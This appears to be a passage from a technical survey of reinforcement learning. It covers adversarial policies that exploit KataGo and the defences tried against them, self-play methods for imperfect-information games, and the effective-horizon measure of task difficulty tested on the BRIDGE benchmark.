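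### How a weak program beats KataGo

KataGo is an open-source Go program that learns by self-play, as AlphaZero does, and is far stronger than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a program solely to beat KataGo. This attacker played against a frozen copy of KataGo and used KataGo's network during search to predict KataGo's replies. Training the attacker took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

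An early attacker tricked KataGo into passing and ending the game too soon, but only when KataGo searched little or not at all. A rule against passing too early stopped this attack. The next attacker lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. KataGo usually rated its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The table shows this attacker's results with 600 simulations per move.

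| KataGo's simulations per move | Attacker's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| None (network only) | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 82% | 50 |
| 10,000,000 | 72% | 50 |

With 4,096 simulations, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. Ten million simulations take more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer. So search helps, but not enough to make the program safe.

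The attacker beats KataGo and KataGo beats amateurs, but amateurs beat the attacker, so the three form a cycle. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the attacker's strategy from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a leading KataGo bot online, and even won after giving it a nine-stone head start.

Other superhuman Go programs share KataGo's weakness. The same attacker, with no further training, won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. Wang and colleagues also describe an attack by Timbers and colleagues that won 90% of games against the network alone in a replica of AlphaZero, and 65% when the replica used 800 simulations.

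Wang and colleagues see their result as evidence against the idea that Go becomes mostly transitive among strong players. Defenders of that idea could reply that KataGo, though superhuman, is still far from perfect play, and so far from the narrow tip of the spinning top, where play is mostly transitive. But in that case, transitivity at the tip can't explain why KataGo's training went so well.

The result fits the error bound better. When KataGo estimated a 99% chance of winning a lost game, it was wrong by almost the full range of possible results. The bound allows a disastrous worst case when ε is that large. Such errors can persist because self-play corrects only the weaknesses it exposes, and KataGo's self-play had not exposed this one.

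### Can training remove the weakness?

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions with the ring attack under way. The original attacker then won none of 50 games against a May 2023 network, even when the network used only 32 simulations per move. But after further training, the attacker won 47% of games against the same network, even when the network used 4,096 simulations per move.

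In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later networks and two other defences. One was nine rounds of alternating training, in which an attacker learned to beat KataGo and KataGo then learned to beat that attacker. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up a representation of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The researchers trained new attackers against each defended program.

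| Defence | Type of attack | Defender's simulations | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions, December 2023 | Offering two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Training on ring positions, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Training on ring positions, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, from a separate attacker | 512 | 81% |
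| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, from a separate attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences made attacks harder, as the 4% shows, but every defended program still lost often to at least one new attacker, usually through another version of the same trick. The vision transformer learned entirely from its own games, so convolutional networks are not the cause of the weakness. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play itself, because an opponent with the same strength and the same way of thinking may never explore the positions these attacks rely on.

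Of these defences, the nine rounds of attack and defence are the closest to the Hoffman–Karp method, since each round looks for a strong reply to the current program. With at least 16 simulations per move, each defender could usually beat all earlier attackers, and attackers generally beat earlier defenders, so the rounds did not simply go in circles. The main obstacle was the computing power needed to find replies, as attack training took 18 times as much as defence training. Nine approximate replies also fall far short of the exact best reply that the theorem requires in every round. Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually succeed.

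Self-play made KataGo superhuman as measured by Elo rating, which reflects average results against opponents who mostly try to play good Go. The theorems for Hoffman–Karp and its approximate version concern the worst case, where KataGo did badly, and do not cover average results. The distinction between average and worst-case results doesn't arise for a single agent in a fixed environment, because it has no opponent who can seek out its weaknesses.

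### Self-play with hidden information

Poker players can't see each other's cards, so a good policy has to be unpredictable, as in rock-paper-scissors. Best replies can then go in circles, and researchers have long considered ordinary self-play unsafe for such games. They have usually adapted methods with convergence proofs instead:

- Fictitious play trains each new policy against the average of all earlier ones. In rock-paper-scissors, that average approaches an even mix.
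- Double oracle trains each new policy against an equilibrium mix of the earlier ones.
- Counterfactual regret minimisation adjusts the policy separately in each situation a player can distinguish, according to how much better each action would have done. The average policy approaches an equilibrium.

The proofs assume exact calculations. With neural networks, the first two methods have to solve a whole reinforcement-learning problem in every round, and the third has to learn from very noisy estimates or explore at random.

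Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, compared these approaches with PPO and two other policy-gradient methods. One of the two, magnetic mirror descent, chooses the policy p that maximises

Σ p(a) q(a) − α KL(p, ρ) − (1/η) KL(p, π).

This is the penalised greedy step with an extra penalty for moving away from a fixed policy ρ, the "magnet". In the rock-paper-scissors example above, each round moved the policy 0.17% further from the equilibrium. With an even mix as the magnet and α = 0.05, each round moves it about 0.33% closer. In other games the magnet may not be an equilibrium, in which case the policy settles on a compromise between the magnet and an equilibrium.

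PPO has similar ingredients. It limits each update and usually adds a bonus for randomness, which works much like a magnet that pulls the policy toward an even mix of actions. *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2024) proves that a policy-gradient method other than standard PPO comes close to such a compromise at some point during self-play, though not necessarily at the end.

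Rudolph and colleagues used five games small enough to calculate exploitability exactly: a version of liar's dice, and four versions of noughts and crosses or 3-by-3 Hex in which players can't see each other's moves. For each of seven algorithms in each game, they ran 50 combinations of settings three times each, then ran the best five combinations ten more times each, for a total of 7,000 runs of ten million steps.

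The policy-gradient methods performed about equally well, and none of the programs based on the three classical methods beat them. The fictitious-play program came close in a few cases. The double-oracle program sometimes found an equilibrium in one version of Hex but did badly in three other games, and the regret-based program was not competitive in any game. R-NaD, which also uses a regularising penalty, sometimes matched PPO but usually did worse.

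Rudolph and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison has limits. Four of the five games are alike, only one algorithm represented each classical method, and longer training or other settings might change the ranking. The policy-gradient methods also had a tuning advantage, because their bonus for randomness started from a value that had already worked in similar games. Even so, a proof that the exact method converges was a poor predictor of how well its neural-network version performed.

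Tseng and colleagues suggested that PSRO, the double-oracle program in this comparison, or DeepNash, a Stratego program built on R-NaD, might find weaknesses in KataGo like the one the ring attack exploits and remove them through training. In Rudolph and colleagues' five games, neither PSRO nor R-NaD produced less exploitable policies than PPO with a well-chosen bonus for randomness. Go is vastly larger and has no hidden information, so the methods could rank differently there, but these results give no reason to expect that a method with a better guarantee would be harder to exploit.

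## Does the structure of the tasks explain the success?

Most of the guarantees so far cover every MDP that meets a few general conditions, so they have to allow for very hard ones. The tasks people give to PPO may be much easier. If so, the tasks are part of the explanation, and a measure of their difficulty should predict which ones a program succeeds on.

### How hard can a task be?

Suppose an episode has T steps with A actions at each, and only one sequence of actions earns a reward. Until an algorithm tries that sequence, it gets no reward in any episode, so it can do no better than trying one sequence after another. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, show that an even chance of success takes about TAᵀ/2 time steps in the worst case. For the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, which has three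 actions, this formula gives about 10²⁵ time steps. PPO learned to play those 50 steps perfectly in fewer than 1.5 million time steps.

Generalisation may help explain the success, because a network that generalises doesn't have to try everything, but good features alone don't guarantee that a program can learn from few episodes. *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Kakade and colleagues, 2019) proves this for a program that is given d features of each state and action, where a weighted sum of the features predicts the action values of every policy to within a small error. If the error is above roughly √(T/d), where T is the number of steps in an episode, some tasks still need a number of episodes that grows exponentially with T. For T = 50, an error of 0.1 crosses this threshold at about 5,000 features, ignoring constants.

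The result holds because a space with thousands of dimensions has room for an enormous number of nearly perpendicular vectors, so the features of different action sequences can be almost unrelated. The program then learns almost nothing about untried sequences from the rewards of those it has tried. This is true even if it knows every transition in advance. The result also covers neural networks, because they can represent any weighted sum.

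Du and colleagues say learning is difficult because it isn't clear in advance which states the values should be fitted on. With a fixed distribution of training data, the fitting would be easy. The classical error bound doesn't reflect this difficulty, because it leaves out the number of samples needed to learn an accurate value function.

Perfect features do not always help either. *Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs With Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions* (Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári, 2020) shows that a program may need exponentially many calls to a simulator even when a weighted sum of the features gives the optimal action values exactly. In the paper's example, the advantage of the best action shrinks exponentially towards the end of the episode, where random rewards can obscure it. The difficulty disappears if the task is fully deterministic, or if weighted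 sums give the values of all policies exactly. The second condition suits policy iteration, which has to evaluate other policies on the way to the optimal one.

So neither a good network nor a sound update rule guarantees fast learning. When programs do learn fast, some property of the tasks must help.

### The effective horizon

Laidlaw and colleagues found a property of many benchmark tasks that might explain the success. A program can act optimally in these tasks by choosing greedily based on the values of a policy that picks every action at random. One round of Howard's method, starting from random play, therefore reaches the optimum.

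The toymaker's task has this property, because spending has the same positive advantage even if the toymaker decides at random. Frankston and Howard's example of a choice between left and right lacks it, because a greedy step from random play goes left, although right is better and a two-step search would choose it.

An algorithm called GORP (greedy over random policy) turns this idea into a measure of difficulty:

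1. List every sequence of k actions from the current step.
2. Play m episodes for each sequence, acting at random once the sequence is over, and average the rewards.
3. Fix the first action of the best sequence and start again from the next step.

Over a whole episode, this takes T²Aᵏm time steps of experience. Let m_k be the smallest m that gives GORP at least an even chance of finding an optimal policy. The effective horizon is

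H = min over k of (k + log_A m_k),

so GORP needs T²Aᴴ time steps. The logarithm converts random episodes into steps of search. With three actions, playing 81 episodes per sequence costs as much as searching four steps deeper.

Tasks of the same size can have very different effective horizons. If a task has ten steps with three actions each, and only the complete correct sequence earns a reward, random play after a correct first action succeeds once in 19,683 episodes. GORP needs about that many episodes per action, so the effective horizon H is about 10, the full length of the task.

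If every correct action earns a reward of 1 instead, a correct first action always leads to a total reward of at least 1, and a wrong one leads to 0. One random episode per action is enough to tell them apart, so H is 1 and GORP needs only 300 time steps. Giving all the rewards at the end makes no difference, because each random episode runs to the end.

Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that the experience needed must sometimes grow exponentially with H. For any H up to T, there are tasks on which every algorithm needs almost as much experience as GORP does.

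### Results on 155 benchmark tasks

Calculating these quantities requires a complete table of a task's states and transitions. Laidlaw and colleagues built such tables for 155 deterministic tasks and called the collection BRIDGE. It contains 67 shortened Atari games, 55 levels of Procgen games and 33 grid puzzles from the MiniGrid benchmark. The tasks have up to tens of millions of states, 3 to 18 actions and 10 to 200 steps. The researchers then trained PPO on each task for up to five million time steps.

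| Is it optimal to act greedily on the random policy's values? | PPO found an optimal policy | PPO did not |
|---|---|---|
| Yes (104 tasks) | 80 | 24 |
| No (51 tasks) | 15 | 36 |

PPO solved 77% of the tasks with the property and 29% of those without it. The property holds in 104 of the 155 tasks, but this is less surprising than it looks because all 33 grid puzzles have it automatically. They reward only reaching a goal, so an action is optimal if random play might still reach the goal after it. Of the other 122 tasks, 71 (58%) have the property.

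The property alone does not make a task easy. The first 15 steps of Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with very rare rewards, also have it, but the calculated bound for GORP there is about four trillion time steps. The effective horizon reflects this difficulty because it includes the number of random episodes.

The next table compares it with other measures for PPO and for DQN, which learns action values with a network and takes the action with the highest value, except when exploring at random. The correlations are between the predicted and actual rankings of the tasks the program solved, ranked by how much experience it needed. The planning window is the number of steps ahead that a program must consider if it ignores all later rewards.

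| Basis of the prediction | Correlation, PPO | Correlation, DQN | Typical error, PPO | Correct on whether PPO succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 0.24 | 0.15 | 72 billion times | 63% |
| States × actions × steps | 0.26 | 0.31 | 20 times | 67% |
| Random episodes needed to try every action in every state | 0.35 | 0.27 | 6.3 million times | 72% |
| Planning window | 0.69 | 0.58 | 110,000 times | 75% |
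| Effective horizon | 0.81 | 0.74 | 31 times | 86% |
| The other program's results | 0.77 | 0.77 | 2.3 times | 85% |

The effective horizon predicts how the tasks rank for one program about as well as the other program's results do. The percentages in the last column are somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose each cut-off to fit the same tasks it was tested on. Simply predicting that PPO succeeds on every task would be right 61% of the time.

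A measure that explains performance should also predict the effect of changing the task. Laidlaw and colleagues made 77 versions of the grid puzzles with extra rewards for approaching the goal, opening doors or picking up objects, designed to leave the optimal policy unchanged. The measure's predictions of how much the required experience would change had a correlation with the actual changes of 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN. The planning window's predictions had a lower correlation for PPO (0.20) but a much higher one for DQN (0.70).

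These predictions were inaccurate about the size of the change, although the paper calls them accurate. The predicted change was typically off by a factor of 2.4 for PPO and 12 for DQN, while predicting no change would have been off by factors of only 1.3 and 1.9.

The definition of the effective horizon can also use a pretrained policy in place of random play. The researchers started PPO from such policies on 82 tasks. The Atari policies imitated human players, and the Procgen policies were trained on other levels. They report that the effective horizon accurately predicted how these policies affected learning, while most of the other measures do not depend on the starting policy. This fits the evidence from language models, where pretraining supplies the first correct answers.

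### Are conservative updates necessary?

DQN solved 117 of the 155 tasks, 22 more than PPO, although it has no trust region and no penalty for changing its policy. The effective horizon also predicts DQN's results nearly as well as PPO's. So success on these tasks doesn't depend on conservative updates. GORP goes straight from random play to a greedy policy, and it needed less experience than DQN on more than half of the tasks.

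This may be one reason the classical bound is so pessimistic. The bound allows for mistakes that accumulate over many rounds, but they cannot accumulate if a single round can reach the optimum.

But a correlation does not show that PPO succeeds in the same way as GORP. Laidlaw and colleagues bring GORP closer to PPO with a version that follows the policy gradient and has a similar guarantee. This version trains the policy for one time step at a time, finishing each before starting the next, and acts at random in all later steps. PPO updates its policy for all time steps at once, so the values it estimates soon stop being those of random play.

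In the successful episodes of random play, the most common actions are those with the highest values under the random policy. *Incoherence in Goal-Conditioned Autoregressive Models* (2025) suggests that deep reinforcement learning approximates filtering for these episodes, which would explain why it struggles where the random policy's values are misleading. In the paper's experiments, policies obtained by filtering often behaved inconsistently when the effective horizon was large.

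### Tasks with random outcomes

In a deterministic task with a fixed start, a program can succeed by memorising a sequence of actions. This fails when the task involves chance, because the program may never see the same state twice. In *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments*, Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues (2023) therefore developed SQIRL, which replaces GORP's averages with a neural network.

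SQIRL also learns one time step at a time. It plays the steps it has already learned, acts at random afterwards, and estimates the random policy's values by training a network to predict the total reward that follows each action. If that is not enough, SQIRL applies up to k−1 rounds of value iteration to the estimates, again by fitting a network. It then fixes the greedy choice for the current step and collects new data for the next.

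The effective horizon also needs a new definition. With total rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1, it becomes

min over k of (k + log_A(1/Δ²)),

where Δ is the smallest difference in value, in any state, between the best action and the next best after k−1 rounds of value iteration. The minimum covers only those k for which acting greedily is optimal. With four actions, k = 1 and Δ = 1/8, the effective horizon is 4. SQIRL's need for data grows exponentially with this number instead of with the length of the episode.

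The theorem assumes that a network trained on samples from some distribution predicts well on new samples from the same distribution. Neural networks usually do this in practice. The assumption also avoids the problem that Du and colleagues identified, because the policy that collects the data stays fixed while the network trains.

In the tests of SQIRL, each BRIDGE task had a 25% chance at every step of repeating the previous action. In more than half of the tasks, acting greedily on the random policy's values still achieved at least 95% of the best possible result. PPO solved 96 tasks, DQN 76, SQIRL 69 and GORP 26.

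PPO now did better than DQN, so conservative updates may be more useful when outcomes are random. But the two algorithms differ in many other ways, and the experiment did not isolate the effect of conservative updates. SQIRL, which like DQN has no trust region, still solved 72% as many tasks as PPO.

SQIRL's results also resembled those of PPO and DQN. It solved 85% of the tasks that both solved, and none that both failed. On the tasks each pair solved, the rank correlation between the amounts of experience they needed was 0.83 for SQIRL and PPO, 0.56 for SQIRL and DQN, and 0.48 for PPO and DQN. On six full-length Atari games, SQIRL scored higher than both in three and lower than both in two.

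But SQIRL had more tuning than its rivals. For every task, Laidlaw and colleagues tried five values of k and searched for the smallest number of episodes that worked. They offer SQIRL as a tool for understanding the other algorithms and do not claim it is equally practical.

### Generalisation is still unexplained

GORP treats each time step as a separate problem, but a network can apply what it learns in one state to others. In a 30-step version of Pong, GORP needed more than 80 million time steps, while PPO and DQN needed fewer than 500,000. Laidlaw and colleagues suspect that the networks learn to hit the ball and then reuse the skill in later rallies. SQIRL allows for generalisation but does not explain it, since its theorem assumes that the network generalises.

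Conserva, Sasso and Rauber (2025) centre their criticism on this in *On the Limits of Tabular Hardness Metrics for Deep RL*. They trained DQN on variants of four kinds of game: simple grids, frozen lakes (grids with dangerous squares), Freeway and Breakout. Its input was either an image or a list of numbers describing the state. The effective horizon is the same in both cases because the underlying task is the same.

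One study used the effective horizon and two other measures of difficulty to predict how much reward DQN lost while learning. A single model for all the games explained 9% of the variation, even though it also included the kind of game and the form of the input. Separate models for each form of input explained 60% when the input was a list of numbers and 30% when it was images. Images made learning harder in the simple grids but easier in Freeway and Breakout, so the single model could not have accounted for the form of the input with one fixed adjustment.

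These results do not directly contradict the BRIDGE correlations. Conserva and colleagues used only four kinds of game, measured something different and assumed linear relationships. But the BRIDGE experiments never tested a program on two forms of the same task, so they could not have detected this effect.

Other measures based on random behaviour have problems too. *Issues with Measuring Task Complexity via Random Policies in Robotic Tasks* (Nkhumise, Talamali and Gilra, 2026) tests two that run networks with random weights and measure how much the weights influence the result. The test tasks require a robot arm to reach a target. One measure rated the task as easier for an arm with two joints than for an arm with one. The other rated it as easier when the arm was rewarded only at the target than when it was rewarded for getting closer. Roboticists expect the opposite in both cases. The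 effective horizon may not share these faults, because it uses random actions and lookahead instead of random networks. However, its definition doesn't cover arms with continuous movements.

*When Do Skills Help Reinforcement Learning?* (2024) bases a simpler measure on the probability that random play solves the task in one episode. For tasks that reward only reaching a goal, the effective horizon H depends on a similar probability. If random play reaches the goal with probability at least p after any action that leaves the goal reachable, then H is at most 1 + log_A(ln(2T)/p).

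### Longer tasks, Go and language models

The BRIDGE tasks are short because longer ones have too many states to list, and results for short tasks may not carry over to longer ones. In Freeway, the calculated bound on the effective horizon is 9.1 for the first 70 steps and 55.4 for the first 100. Longer tasks may also need more complicated policies, which are harder for a network to learn even from perfect values, as *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025) points out.

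Laidlaw and colleagues compared GORP, PPO and DQN on deterministic versions of seven full-length Atari games. GORP beat both of the others in two games and just one of them in three more. The researchers could not calculate the effective horizon for these games, so the results are only indirect evidence that it matters there.

Go has far too many positions for such a calculation, and random play is a less reliable guide to a move's value when there is an opponent. Suppose one move secures a draw, while another sets a trap that wins against 29 of the opponent's 30 possible replies and loses to the other one. Against random replies the trap is worth 0.93 and the draw 0, so a greedy player sets the trap and loses to a good opponent. A search that considers the opponent's best reply avoids this mistake. The property that makes many Atari tasks easy is therefore probably less common in Go and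 chess, where AlphaZero relies on search.

Language-model tasks are also very different from those in BRIDGE. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are ten billion possible two-token sequences. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) analyses a transformer, the type of network behind language models, that learns only from whether its final result is correct. If the problems are longer than a critical length, the training signal at the start is exponentially small, as in the example with a single rewarded sequence. But unlike a pretrained model, that transformer starts out behaving almost at random. For language models, the effective horizon would therefore have to use the pretrained model's own answers in place of random play, and the BRIDGE experiments tested that idea only on games.
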